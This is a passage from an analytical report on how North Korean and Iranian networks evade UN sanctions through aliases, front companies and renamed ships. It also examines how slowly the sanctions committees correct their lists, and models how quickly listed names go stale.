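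The panel linked Taeryonggang to Namchongang by comparing their letterheads, which had the same telephone and fax numbers. It recommended adding the new alias, an address and the numbers to Namchongang's entry. The amended entry of June 2017, in a press release by the United Nations (2017), includes both numbers. Investigators can use them to identify a new alias if the company keeps its office, but matching the telephone number without its extension could link unrelated companies. The panel gave the same main number, +850-2-18111, with different extensions for Namchongang, Green Pine and Pan Systems Pyongyang, probably because they shared an exchange.

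The panel also found leads in company addresses and directors' names. Several commercial websites listed Namhung at the address of Korea Sobaeksu United Corporation, which the EU had sanctioned in 2010. China had revoked both companies' registrations on the same day in October 2012. Sobaeksu's director had the same name as Yun Ho-jin, the listed director of Namchongang. The Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission's copy of the UN list, *List of individuals and entities* (2023), gives Yun's date of birth but no passport number. The panel described Sobaeksu, Namchongang and KOMID as possibly linked.

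Investigators can also discover a possible alias by accident. The listed Bank of East Land in Pyongyang sent a parcel to a company abroad, and the carrier misrouted it. Officials in the country where it ended up found that it contained a holiday gift and a greeting card signed by the president of "Haedong Bank". The panel began investigating whether Haedong Bank was another name for the Bank of East Land.

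### SAD Import Export

A listed company can also keep its name and trade through another firm. On 15 February 2011, a month before the Yas Air seizure, Turkish officials stopped a truck from Iran at Kilis, on the Syrian border, carrying 1,700 kilograms of the explosive RDX, 890 kilograms of gunpowder, detonators and solid rockets. The named sender, SAD Import Export Company, was not on the UN list, but documents found with the cargo also named Parchin Chemical Industries and 7th of Tir Industries, two listed subsidiaries of Iran's state arms maker, the Defence Industries Organization.

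SAD had sent arms before. The same consignor and consignee appear in the papers for the cargo of the Monchegorsk, a ship intercepted in Cyprus, whose case came before the committee in early 2009. Both cargoes included propellant charges for 120-millimetre mortar shells. The invoice for the truck referred to earlier deliveries by sea to the Syrian ports of Latakia or Tartus, and to a 2006 contract for 20 shipments. The committee listed SAD on the same day as Yas Air, on the grounds that it had assisted Parchin and 7th of Tir. Susan Rice, then the US ambassador to the UN, said the two firms were "significantly involved in Iranian arms smuggling", according to Naharnet's *Security Council Sanctions 2 Iran Firms over Syria Arms Supplies*.

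SAD was a thin disguise. Screening the consignor's name would have found nothing, but the rest of the papers named two listed companies and plainly described the explosives. The Iran panel noted that the senders of these cargoes, unlike earlier senders, had not tried to hide them physically. It thought Iran might have been confident of getting the goods through, short of time or careless.

The panel had less to report on front companies that bought goods for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Governments told it that Iranian buyers used such companies, gave false end users, sent the same request to many suppliers and relied on Iranians living abroad. Manufacturers described signs that could identify these buyers even under new names. A buyer might change the delivery address shortly before shipment, or several agents might send similar enquiries with the same characteristic misspellings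 in their lists of goods. A manufacturer that kept old enquiries could therefore suspect that several apparently unconnected agents were buying for the same customer.

Firms could move money for Iran in the same way. The panel learned of a small company, led by an Iranian expatriate, that had not worked in finance until it began forwarding funds from an Iranian bank to recipients around the world. It handled about $11 billion in 18 months. The bank was not under sanctions, and the panel warned that some arrangements of this kind might serve only to protect lawful trade from the effects of unilateral sanctions.

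### Glocom from end to end

The clearest picture of a whole network comes from a shipment of military radios. In July 2016 a UN member state reported intercepting 45 boxes sent by air from China to a company in Eritrea. The North Korea panel inspected them and found high-frequency radios, microphones with encryption, antennas and camouflaged rucksacks. Some boxes were labelled "Glocom", short for Global Communications Co. The rucksacks were stiffened with Korean-language cigarette packaging and labels that read "made in DPR Korea".

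Glocom presented itself as a Malaysian maker of radios for armies and paramilitary forces. On its website, it claimed to be present in more than ten countries and to have appeared at a regional arms fair three times since 2006. But Glocom was not a registered company, and the panel found no trace of it at the address it gave. Two registered Malaysian firms acted for it. International Golden Services was the contact on the website, and International Global Systems had registered the site.

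Pan Systems Pyongyang was behind both. An invoice to one of Glocom's suppliers had Pan Systems Pyongyang's address on it, Glocom's stamp included the letters "NKPY-PAN", and someone had blurred or blacked out Korean characters in Glocom's catalogue. Glocom's director, Pyon Won Gun, was North Korean. The panel concluded that the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main intelligence agency, ran Pan Systems Pyongyang.

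| Role in the network | Company or agency | On the UN list in February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Reconnaissance General Bureau | Yes |
| Operating company | Pan Systems Pyongyang | No |
| Brand that customers saw | Glocom | No |
| Registered companies in Malaysia | International Golden Services, International Global Systems | No |
| Bank | Daedong Credit Bank | Yes |
| Source of some of the funds | KOMID, Hyoksin Trading Corporation | Yes |
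| Shipper to Eritrea | Beijing Chengxing Trading | No |

A radio supplier in Hong Kong or an army in Africa would have dealt with the firms in the middle of the network, none of which was on the sanctions list. The listed parties were the agency that ran the network, its bank and two other arms traders. The freeze still covered Glocom, but a supplier had to know about the connection with Pyongyang to apply it, and the front companies were there to hide that connection.

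Pan Systems began as a genuine foreign partnership. The director of Pan Systems in Singapore told the panel that he started doing business with North Korea in 1996. Almost two years later Ryang Su Nyo, who became the director of the Pyongyang company, suggested an unofficial representative office in Pyongyang to help her with sales and logistics. For about ten years the two offices worked together to supply information technology to North Korea. The partnership gave the Pyongyang office a Singaporean company's name, which gave it access to foreign-currency accounts at Daedong Credit Bank that North Korean rules denied to purely local firms.

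From 1998, according to the panel, the network used dollar and euro accounts at Daedong to pay for parts. The money went through bank accounts in China to more than 20 companies, mostly in mainland China, Hong Kong or Singapore, that sold mainly ordinary electronic goods, radio components and casings. Buying gradually shifted from Singapore to China because prices were lower, Singapore's rules were strict and transport was more direct. Hong Kong companies also initiated dollar payments for Glocom that cleared through American banks in New York.

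The suppliers had little reason for suspicion because the parts were cheap and widely available. The profit came from assembling them into military equipment. Glocom sold one radio model for around $8,000 with accessories, though its five electronic cards were worth about $15 in total. The panel considered this a significant change for North Korea, which had previously concentrated on refurbishing Soviet-era arms.

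Money came back from a major bank in Malaysia, from North Korean trading companies and from North Korea's consulate in Shenyang. Ryang also paid cash into the accounts. In February 2014 Malaysian police arrested her and two colleagues on suspicion of trying to smuggle $450,000 out of the country. She said the money belonged to the North Korean embassy. A year later the network changed the name on one of its accounts from International Global Systems to International Golden Services.

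The shipment to Eritrea also led the panel to KOMID. Pei Minhao, the majority owner of the shipper Beijing Chengxing, was a director of Beijing New Technology, which a member state identified as a KOMID front company. Commercial databases also listed him as director of Guangcaiweixing, which had shipped another suspect cargo to Eritrea that a state detained and reported to the committee in August 2012. Another of his companies was sending military goods to Eritrea four years after that cargo was intercepted.

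Exposing the network had modest effects at first. The panel wrote to the Malaysian front companies, and the Glocom website closed shortly afterwards. The panel also asked Malaysia whether it would freeze the two companies' assets and expel Kim Chang Hyok, the network's representative there, but had received no answer when it finished its report in early 2017. The Chinese business register still showed Beijing Chengxing as active. One state had listed Pan Systems Pyongyang unilaterally in March 2016, four months before the shipment, and the panel now asked the committee to list it too.

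### Directors and registration agents

The networks behind other listed companies were similar. The North Korea panel found that they depended on a few experienced agents, each of whom might run several companies and use each for a different kind of business. One such agent was Kim Chol-sam, the representative of Daedong Credit Bank in the Chinese port of Dalian. In 2006 he set up an electronics company there under a Chinese name, which helped him get a work permit and residence status. He was also a director of DCB Finance, the bank's front company in the British Virgin Islands, and held at least eight accounts in Chinese banks.

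When Kim registered another company in Hong Kong, Hongdae International, he posed as a South Korean. He gave a false home address in Seoul and entered his country as "Korea", both there and beside his North Korean passport number. Anyone who looked up the number could have discovered that he was North Korean. He also paid the Beijing office of a Hong Kong company to help him set up several more companies. Such services have many honest customers, and for a modest fee they provide a company with a name, a registered address and the papers to open a bank account.

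A shared address is weak evidence that two companies are connected. DCB Finance had the same address as four companies that a Chinese firm, Dandong Hongxiang, used to process payments for Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, another North Korean bank. The two networks may have been working together, or they may only have used the same registration agent. The case against Dandong Hongxiang rests on stronger evidence. According to the US Justice Department's court filing, the bank guaranteed or financed the firm's sales from December 2009 until at least September 2015. The firm made dollar payments for the bank through front companies in the British Virgin Islands, the Seychelles and Hong Kong. None of these companies, including Dandong Hongxiang, had a name that would have suggested a North Korean bank.

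Dandong Hongxiang was also an example of a wider trend, reported by the panel, towards agents who were not North Korean and companies whose registration papers "show no trace" of the country. Earlier fronts often had a North Korean director, whose name or passport could draw attention in a way that a Chinese or Malaysian owner's did not. The newer companies still needed instructions and money from Pyongyang, so investigators had to look for contacts and payments that the company registers did not record.

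Green Pine used both kinds of company. Kim Song Il, a North Korean, was the director of Greenpine International in Hong Kong and of two trading firms in Beijing that it partly owned. American prosecutors charged him with trying to buy night-vision equipment and other controlled military goods. The panel found that the signature on his plea agreement was identical to the one on his Hong Kong company papers. Customs records showed that one of his Beijing firms had exported boat engines and radar to Angola, where Green Pine had supplied patrol boats. The panel concluded from this evidence that his companies were fronts for Green Pine. Choe Kwang Hyok, a former legal representative of Green Pine, ran King Helong, whose Chinese shareholders were directors of three more companies in Hong Kong.

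A corporate agent can also be involved with the ship carrying the cargo. In 2016 Egypt intercepted the Jie Shun, a Cambodian-flagged ship, with about 24,000 disassembled rocket-propelled grenades and parts for about 4,600 more hidden under iron ore. Zhang Qiao had arranged the ship's insurance, served as its emergency contact and, through his company Bene Star, registered its operator, K-Brothers Marine, in the Marshall Islands. The two companies shared a fax number. Zhang said he was only a consultant and that K-Brothers was separate from him. Another businessman, Fan Mintian, who held the ship's safety-management document, also said he was a consultant.

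### Diplomats

North Korean embassy staff also acted as agents. An embassy posting gives an agent a legal reason to live abroad, a secure office and, in most cases, immunity from arrest. In March 2016 the Council listed two representatives of Tanchon Commercial Bank in Vietnam, who turned out to be the third secretary and a staff member of the embassy in Hanoi. Vietnam told the panel that it had never authorized the bank to open a branch and had no information on it. By using embassy staff, the bank could operate there without a local company that the authorities might find.

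Kim Hyok Chan, a secretary at the embassy in Luanda, represented Green Pine in Angola. He negotiated contracts for refurbishing navy patrol boats, obtained spare parts and oversaw the work. The panel had contracts with his signature. It recommended that the committee list him and wrote to Angola to recommend his expulsion. The EU listed him in October 2017, according to Better Regulation's *List of persons referred to in point (c) of Article 23(1)*. In Egypt, a diplomatic note of December 2013 authorized An Jong Hyuk, a diplomat there, to sign contracts and do banking business for Saeng Pil, one of Green Pine's aliases.

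Diplomats also moved money and valuables. In March 2015 Bangladesh seized 26.7 kilograms of gold, worth $1.4 million, from the hand luggage of the first secretary of the North Korean embassy in Dhaka. He had flown to Singapore and back that day and had made about one such trip a month for 15 months. When a North Korean company sent Scud missile parts from Beijing to Egypt, a man who gave his name as Yin paid the freight charge of 7,500 renminbi in cash near the North Korean embassy in Beijing, with no paperwork.

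A diplomat who changes posts can be as hard to track as a renamed company. Choe Chan Il directed Korea Heungjin's office in the Chinese border city of Dandong. A man of the same name had directed a KOMID-like company in Dalian in 2005, and a Choe Chan Il was first secretary at the North Korean embassy in Beijing in 2012. The name is uncommon and its Chinese characters matched exactly, so the panel thought that the director and the diplomat could be the same person, but it was still investigating. This reasoning fails with common names. The panel's report mentions a KOMID official called Kim Song Chol and a Kim Song Chol whom Sri Lankan police arrested with $167,000 in cash. It describes the second as an overseas worker carrying wages home and does not connect the two.

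### Accounts in Asia

To buy parts or collect payment, a network needs a bank account in a place where dollars, euros or renminbi are easy to trade. North Korean banks could open few such accounts once foreign banks cut ties with them. Foreign banks closed Daedong Credit Bank's accounts in 2005, and its owners set up DCB Finance to make transfers in its place. Its representative in Dalian, Kim Chol-sam, handled transactions worth millions of dollars and exchanged worn, low-value dollar notes from North Korea for newer notes of higher value. By 2014 the bank had also opened offices in Shenyang and Dandong, which worked with the one in Dalian.

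These offices were registered as ordinary companies, so the rules for foreign banks did not apply to them and bank supervisors had no reason to inspect them. The panel wanted the committee to make clear that companies doing the work of banks count as banks. Trading companies could provide the same service on a smaller scale. If a trading firm uses its own Hong Kong account to pay suppliers on behalf of several North Korean companies, the receiving bank sees only the trading firm. The Glocom network had received funds from KOMID and Hyoksin and had sent money to Greenpine International, so an investigation of one listed company could uncover payments by others.

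### Denials, silence and missing cases

The panels had to rely heavily on what governments chose to tell them. The statement that Beijing New Technology was a KOMID front came from an unnamed member state, so outsiders cannot assess the intelligence behind it. Other states did not answer, and the North Korea panel heard nothing from the consignee of the radios in Eritrea. China searched its cargo and customs records for June and July 2016 and told the panel it had found no such shipment from the mainland. It also said it knew of no relationship between Green Pine and King Helong.

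Russia objected when the panel wrote to it about a Russian company that was recorded in China as a partner in a venture with a North Korean bank. The Russian government replied that the letter did not mention "a single designated entity" and that it therefore saw no grounds to investigate. Front companies are normally unlisted, so a state that investigates only listed names will find few of them.

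Some people disputed the panel's account, with plausible reasons. The director of Pan Systems in Singapore said he had known nothing of Ryang's activities for ten years and that her visits to Singapore were for medical treatment. The panel counted seven visits between 2014 and 2016, and had information that he met her and made sure the network's Malaysian representative would attend an annual staff dinner. This is evidence that they stayed in touch, but it does not by itself show that he knew about the radios.

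The panel used commercial websites to show that branches of Namhung, Heungjin and other companies were still active, but such sites often keep old entries. China said it had revoked Heungjin's licence in 2006 and the Dandong office's in 2015. A company shown on a website may therefore have closed years ago, or it may have carried on after losing its licence. The panel also found that listed companies were gradually disappearing from public business registers, which left it more dependent on these websites.

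The public record on Iran contains particularly little about nuclear procurement. The 2012 panel received no reports of violations involving equipment with possible uses in nuclear weapons, though it knew that states had intercepted more goods than they reported. Its best documented cases were arms shipments to Syria. The UN Panel of Experts (2015) again noted an overall lack of reports. It suggested that Iran might have reduced its prohibited activities, or that states might have refrained from reporting violations to avoid disturbing the nuclear negotiations.

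## How lists are corrected and how quickly they go stale

A company can drop a listed name quickly, but the sanctions committee corrects its list only after somebody notices the change, a government brings it to the committee and all fifteen members accept it. Banks then have to wait for the new entry to reach their software. A list is stale to the degree that it no longer matches the names its targets use, which depends on how often names change and how long corrections take.

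### The steps of a correction

| Step | Who carries it out | Who can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Expert panels, governments, journalists, private analysts | A state that keeps its registers or seizure reports to itself |
| Report | A Panel of Experts or, for North Korea since 2024, a group of eleven states | For a panel, any permanent Council member when the mandate needs renewing |
| Proposal | A government, often using a panel's recommendation | Governments that see no point in trying |
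| Decision | The sanctions committee | Any one of its fifteen members |
| Publication | The UN secretariat | Normally no one |
| National adoption | Each government | That government, for its own territory |
| Screening | Banks, exporters and their software suppliers | Each firm, for its own customers |

Detection has often depended on small details, such as a telephone number on a letterhead or a parcel that went to the wrong country. A panel then reported the finding and made recommendations. In one report on North Korea, the panel recommended listing seven people and three companies for activities ranging from banking to exporting luxury goods, according to NK News.

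Governments can also make their own proposals. In November 2025 an American official said that the United States would ask the committee to list seven ships for carrying North Korean coal and iron ore to China. The trade traditionally earns North Korea between $200 million and $400 million a year, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US wants UN sanctions on seven vessels over North Korea exports* (2025). The committee received the nominations in December. It was still considering them on 29 May 2026, according to the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations' *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026). In that statement, ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service called on the committee to act swiftly and gave an IMO number for every ship. The ship with the number 1079345 already has two names, Sophia and Prada.

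Any committee member can block a proposal by objecting to it, without another member's support or a public explanation. The same rule applies to changing or removing an existing entry. A state can therefore protect a listed company by objecting to the addition of its new alias, which may help the company nearly as much as delisting it. One member can also keep a defunct company on the list. The Council can bypass the committee by putting names in a resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

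The UN publishes changes to the list quickly. The committee last changed the entry for Mansudae, the North Korean monument builder, on Friday 13 November 2026. The UN secretariat announced the change the following Monday in a press release, a note to the missions in New York and an e-mail to subscribers, including private firms. The e-mail, copied on the blog Mr. Sanctions, links to a log of every update since 2018 and to the full list in XML, a format that screening programs can import.

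The speed of national adoption varies much more. Britain copied the Mansudae change the next day, but the European Union can take months. The UN committee amended 16 North Korean entries on 29 June 2023, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends 16 Entries on Its Sanctions List* (2023). The EU seems to have made the matching change 137 days later, on 13 November, in the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2576* (2023). The first five people whose entries the regulation replaced have the same numbers as the first five in the UN notice (2, 3, 4, 8 and 12). The regulation replaced 23 people's entries, more than the UN had amended in June, so the EU may also have been catching up on earlier changes.

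The EU sometimes waits to adopt UN corrections until it has other changes to make. On 17 September 2024 the UN committee updated one person's details, and the EU put the update into its own law later that year, in a regulation that also updated the entries for 21 people and four entities on the EU's separate lists. The person was under sanctions throughout, but a bank that relied only on the EU's list would have been using the old details in the meantime, possibly without a birth date that the UN had already published.

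When an alias is added to the list, a bank has to screen its existing customers again as well as new ones, in case someone opened an account under that alias before it was listed.

### Nine years of the Mansudae entry

The Council listed Mansudae in August 2017, about six months after the panel recommended it. The entry was first corrected almost five years later, on 26 July 2022, and again more than four years after that, on 13 November 2026.

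The latest correction was probably a small deletion, and the entry apparently gained no new name. The committee strikes through deleted words in its notices and underlines added ones, but plain-text copies lose these marks, so deleted words still appear as ordinary text. Apart from the new date, the November 2026 notice has the same wording as the United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends 44 Entries on Its Sanctions List* (2022).

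Mansudae's entry could have gained several names. The database OpenSanctions links Mansudae to companies that the entry does not mention, including a subsidiary, Mansudae Overseas Projects Architectural and Technical Services (Pty) Limited; an affiliate, MOP Group Algeria LLC; and Korean Art and Monument (Proprietary) Ltd. OpenSanctions' *Mansudae Art Museum* describes a gallery in China that reportedly showed and sold work by the listed Mansudae Art Studio in 2018.

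Screening software would probably stop a payment to the subsidiary or the museum, because "Mansudae" is a distinctive word. Nothing in the names MOP Group Algeria or Korean Art and Monument would trigger a match. But the committee could not simply copy all these names into the entry, because OpenSanctions also includes companies with looser ties, such as August 26 Holding Company, which hired Mansudae as a construction subcontractor. Being a customer does not make a company an alias, and the committee would need evidence that Mansudae owned or controlled a company before treating it as part of the same group.

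### What the committee has corrected

On 30 March 2018 the committee added 22 entries to the North Korea list and designated 27 ships, according to Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. It may not have added a new person or company since. Its notices of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 discussed here all amend existing entries.

In 2018 the committee could list companies within about three months of an incident involving their ships. The companies it added that March included Chonmyong Shipping, whose ship Chon Myong 1 had transferred fuel at sea in late December 2017, and First Oil JV, whose tanker Paek Ma had taken part in a similar operation in mid-January.

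Corrections to older entries took far longer. In the July 2022 notice, the alias fields for OMM, the North Korean shipping company, end with a stray "na", the committee's mark for an empty field. This suggests that the committee was adding aliases for the first time. If so, OMM's entry had no alias for eight years. The five aliases of Korea Tangun Trading Corporation, which buys goods for North Korea's weapons research, have the same stray mark. The committee listed Tangun in July 2009, so its entry probably had no alias for thirteen years. The entry for Foreign Trade Bank seems to have lacked its Korean name, Mooyokbank, for almost five years.

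The June 2023 copy of the list had no birth date or alias for Hwang Sok-hwa, the atomic energy official. The committee added both on 29 June 2023, almost fourteen years after listing him. On the same day it added a birth date for Mun Cho'ng-Ch'o'l, an official of Tanchon Commercial Bank, and an alias that is just his name without the apostrophes.

An entry can also go stale without a name change, because documents expire. The July 2022 notice gives a passport number and an expiry date of 4 July 2017 for Kang Mun Kil, the Namchongang representative who was also running the Taeryonggang company in Dalian. A bank can still search its old records for the number, but Kang would have needed a new passport to open an account in 2022.

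The committee has recorded complete changes of name for two government bodies, both in 2024. In March it recorded the defence ministry's new name and entered the British and American spellings of "defence" as aliases, according to the UN Security Council. On 15 April it changed the space agency's listed name from the National Aerospace Development Administration (NADA) to the National Aerospace Technology Administration (NATA) and moved the old name to the field for former names. China's foreign ministry reposted the UN Security Council notice of this change. Neither body was hiding its identity, and fifteen governments can agree more easily on a ministry's new name than on whether a trading firm in Dalian is a front company.

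### North Korea after the panel

Russia's veto in March 2024 ended fourteen years of monitoring by UN experts, and the panel disbanded the next month. The committee can still amend the list, as it did in September 2024 and November 2026, but it has no investigators of its own.

In October 2024, eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to fill the gap. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. According to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the team publishes reports on violations of the UN sanctions, based on open sources and information from its members. Its latest report, published in September 2026, is about North Korean workers abroad. The statement also urges the Council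 to bring back the panel with its old strength and structure.

Unlike the panel, the MSMT has no UN mandate, so Russia cannot veto its renewal. Its members can share intelligence with one another without first persuading a panel that included Russian and Chinese experts. But the panel's experts were supposed to be independent, and their findings went to the committee as a UN document. The MSMT's findings come from eleven governments, most of which have their own sanctions against North Korea, so other states can dismiss them more easily. A company registry or bank in China has even less reason to answer the MSMT's questions than it had to answer the panel's.

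The MSMT cannot change the UN list. France, Britain and the United States are members of the MSMT and permanent members of the Council, so they can propose a new alias to the committee, but they still need Russia and China to agree. The proposal on the seven ships is a fair test of this process because its supporters described the evidence as clear. The committee had still not acted on it after five months.

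Private researchers also continue to find evasion. The Open Source Centre, a research organization that works from public information, briefed the Security Council on 30 April 2026 about ships that were carrying North Korean coal and iron ore. It used pictures of the ships, reconstructed voyages, records of port calls and signs of false position signals. The joint statement of May 2026 names five more ships from this work, again with IMO numbers. The researchers identified the ships without help from a UN panel, but no UN panel now puts such evidence before the committee with a formal recommendation.

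New names now go mainly onto national lists. On 28 October 2026, the eleven MSMT countries and the European Union issued another statement (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions*, 2026). It drew attention to the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyberattacks and the sending of workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A bank in Sydney or Frankfurt can't deal with a company on these lists, but a bank in a country that applies only UN sanctions may not know the company is listed.

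### The restored Iran list

The UN sanctions on Iran returned through a procedure that diplomats call snapback. The Council had lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal, through Resolution 2231. The resolution allowed a party to the deal to complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which states normally use to block sanctions, could be used to restore them.

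Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. The sanctions returned on 27 September, along with the committee and the authority to appoint a panel, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The restored list had 43 people and 78 entities.

When the list regained legal force, its entries were at least nine years and eight months out of date, unless someone at the UN had revised them after the committee and the panel ceased to exist in January 2016. Many were older. The entry for the airline Yas Air dated from December 2012, and those for the three IRISL companies from June 2010. Irano Hind's ships were already changing flags in 2012, and the UN experts who had tracked them stopped work when the panel closed.

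The Iran committee has been unable to make any updates, even uncontroversial corrections, because it has no chair to circulate proposals. Council members had not agreed by September 2026 on who would chair their committees that year, which left the Iran committee unable to do any work, according to The National (2026).

The panel never had any members because the Council had to agree on them by consensus and never did, Nichols (2026) reported for Reuters in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Diplomats told The National that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates proposed by the UN secretariat in April. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an American draft resolution that would have extended the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

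Russia and China deny that there is a valid list to correct. They argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme ended with it. Vasily Nebenzya, the Russian ambassador, called the committee illegitimate and said that snapback had never taken place, according to Iran's Mehr News Agency. Sarah MacIntosh, the British ambassador, said that the sanctions remained fully in force and bound every member state. Banks in Moscow and London can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same entry applies.

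With no panel, the International Atomic Energy Agency is the main independent body reporting on Iran's nuclear programme. On 10 September 2026 its board asked its director general to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. But the agency's inspectors check nuclear sites and materials, so they would be unlikely to notice that a trading company had changed its name. They have also had difficulty carrying out those checks in Iran.

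### Time to evade, detect and amend

A correction can be late because investigators were slow to find the new name or because the committee was slow to accept it. OMM's fleet is the clearest case in which all the relevant dates are known, and most of the delay there came from the committee. According to shipping records, the ships took new names between four and 65 days after OMM was listed on 28 July 2014. An analyst alerted the UN to the changes in October, and the panel had documented them by December. The committee did not add three aliases until July 2022, and it never added the 34 companies that the panel had connected with the fleet.

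Other delays can be dated from at least one end.

| Entry | What started the clock | When it reached the UN list | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Oil JV, new listing | Fuel transfer at sea, mid-January 2018 | 30 March 2018 | About 2½ months |
| Chonmyong Shipping, new listing | Fuel transfer at sea, late December 2017 | 30 March 2018 | About 3 months |
| Mansudae, new listing | Panel's recommendation, February 2017 | 5 August 2017 | About 6 months |
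| East Sea Shipping, alias of OMM | Panel's proposal, early 2015 | 26 July 2022 | More than 7 years |
| Namhung, alias of Namchongang | Registration of an office in Beijing, October 2005 | March 2016 | More than 10 years |

The new listings in the table took months, while the aliases took years. Five cases are too few for a general rule, and the new listings date from 2017 and 2018, when the Council was passing one resolution after another on North Korea. A plausible reason for the difference is that a new listing is a political response to a recent event, and governments want to be seen making it. Adding an alias is a clerical change that can wait for the next batch, such as the one that updated 44 entries in July 2022.

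Detection delays are probably longer than these cases suggest, because the table leaves out names that investigators have never found, however long they have been in use.

### A formula for staleness

A simple model shows how much the interval between updates matters. Suppose that every name on a list is correct on the day of an update, and that names then lapse at a constant rate r per year. After t years, the share of names still in use is e^(−rt). If the next update comes after T years, the average share in use over the whole interval is

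(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

This average is the list's coverage. The half-life, the time in which half the names lapse, is 0.693 divided by r.

The fleet of the Iranian shipping line IRISL provides a rough value for r. Most of its ships had "Iran" in their names in March 2008. By the end of April 2012, about 50 months later, fewer than 10 of more than 130 did, or at most about 8 per cent. If all the ships had such names at the start, r is about 0.62 a year and the half-life is 13 to 14 months. If only 60 per cent did, r is about 0.5 a year and the half-life is about 17 months. At these rates, a list of the fleet's names updated yearly would have had an average coverage of 75 to 79 per cent. This coverage figure is hypothetical, because the UN had no such list.

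The ships seem to have changed names less often once their names no longer contained "Iran". If every ship had kept changing its name at 0.5 to 0.62 times a year, the fleet of 110 to 130 ships would have made roughly 225 to 335 changes by April 2012. The Iran panel counted "more than 150", a phrase it probably would not have used for 225. If the 150 changes are spread evenly over the fleet and the period, the rate falls to about 0.3 a year, the half-life rises to 28 months, and coverage with yearly updates rises to about 86 per cent.

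For OMM's ships, the same formula gives a far shorter half-life of about 35 days. Of the 14 ships the company controlled when it was listed, one still had its old name 135 days later, which makes r about 7.1 a year. The table compares the two fleets, using the higher and lower IRISL rates calculated from the share of ships with "Iran" in their names.

| Time between updates | Average coverage, IRISL rates | Average coverage, OMM rate |
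|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97–98% | 75% |
| 1 year | 75–79% | 14% |
| 5 years | 31–37% | 3% |

The committee first amended the Mansudae entry almost five years after listing it, so the bottom row is closer to the committee's practice than the middle row.

The OMM column needs a lot of caution. Only the Mu Du Bong kept its name, and Mexico was detaining it. If it had been free to leave and OMM had renamed it too, no old names would have remained and the formula would have given no finite rate. The half-life also depends on the end date. It is 35 days if measured to the panel's cut-off date in December, but 17 days if measured to the last recorded renaming on 1 October.

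After OMM was listed on 28 July 2014, two of its ships kept their names for four days, four for 35 days, seven for 65 days and one for the whole year. A list of the fleet's names from that day, left uncorrected for a year, would therefore have been correct for 968 of a possible 5,110 ship-days, or 19 per cent.

The constant-rate model assumes that names keep lapsing at the same rate after each update. OMM's ships instead changed names together within about two months and then mostly kept the new ones, at least until the panel's next report. If the committee had corrected the names on 15 October 2014, two weeks after the last change, and no ship had changed again that year, coverage over the first year would have been about 92 per cent. The same correction a year after the listing would have left first-year coverage at 19 per cent. When ships change names only once, the timing of the update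 matters more than the number of updates in a decade.

That calculation assumes that OMM would not have reacted to the correction. It might well have, since its ships had already changed names once in response to a listing. If a company drops every listed name after a fixed delay d following each update, the coverage is d/T as long as d is shorter than T. OMM's 13 renamed ships took 46 days on average, so each yearly update would cover them for only about 46 days, a coverage of about 13 per cent, however many years the committee kept it up. A company may not want to pay for new papers and paint every year, though, and the panels' records of one fleet over a year or two are not enough to show how long it would keep doing so.

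The model also assumes that an update is correct on the day it takes effect, which the delays in detection and amendment make unlikely. If the names in an update are already L years old when they reach a bank, coverage is multiplied by a further e^(−rL). At the IRISL rates with yearly updates, the 137 days between a UN amendment and the EU's own would reduce coverage from 75–79 per cent to about 60–65 per cent. A delay of 21 months, the time the UN took to list Yas Air after the seizure in Turkey, would reduce it to 25–33 per cent. The second example combines an airline's delay with a shipping line's rate, which do not strictly belong together, but it shows that frequent updates do little good if their information is old.

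### Why ships are a poor guide to companies

Unlike a ship, a trading company can start using a new name without giving up the old one. NDIC, one of Green Pine's aliases, kept its listed name at home while King Helong did business for Green Pine in Beijing and Hong Kong. The listed name was still valid, but many foreign customers no longer saw it. For companies, coverage should mean the share of their foreign business done under listed names, but nobody outside the companies has that figure.

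If the ship rates applied to the Iran list, less than 1 per cent of its names would still be in use after nine years and eight months. That is very unlikely for large state bodies such as the Defence Industries Organization, which have factories, staff and a place in the government's budget, and have little reason to give up their names at home. It is more plausible for small procurement firms, which exist mainly on paper, so a single rate would not fit a list that includes both.

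To measure how quickly a whole list goes stale, a researcher would need the date of every correction and the date each target changed its name. The UN's public log gives the correction dates for every update since 2018. The dates of name changes are known only for cases that investigators pursued, and these are a biased sample because panels had much more reason to write about firms that had changed their names than about firms that had not. OpenSanctions and similar databases could help fill this gap by showing when a linked company first appeared in a register, though a company may be registered years before or after it starts working for a listed one.

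In July 2026 the US Treasury removed 84 targets from its own sanctions list that it no longer considered priorities, on the grounds that they were dead people, defunct entities or parties sanctioned decades ago, according to The Korea Times' *US removes sanctions on 84 targets, including NK firm, in 'modernization' effort* (2026). This is evidence that lists collect entries that are no longer useful. It does not show how quickly entries go stale, because the removals were partly a matter of policy and the 84 include only the targets that officials chose to remove.

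One of the 84 was Tangun, which the United States and the UN had both sanctioned in 2009. According to the newspaper, it was also known as Korea Kuwolsan Trading, Korea Ryenhap 2 Trading and the foreign affairs bureau of the Second Academy of Natural Sciences. None of these names is among the five aliases that the UN committee had listed by July 2022. The American decision does not affect the UN listing, so a bank that screens against both lists still has to stop a payment to Tangun, but it can now find those three names only in its old copies of the American list.

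## Rules that do not depend on a name

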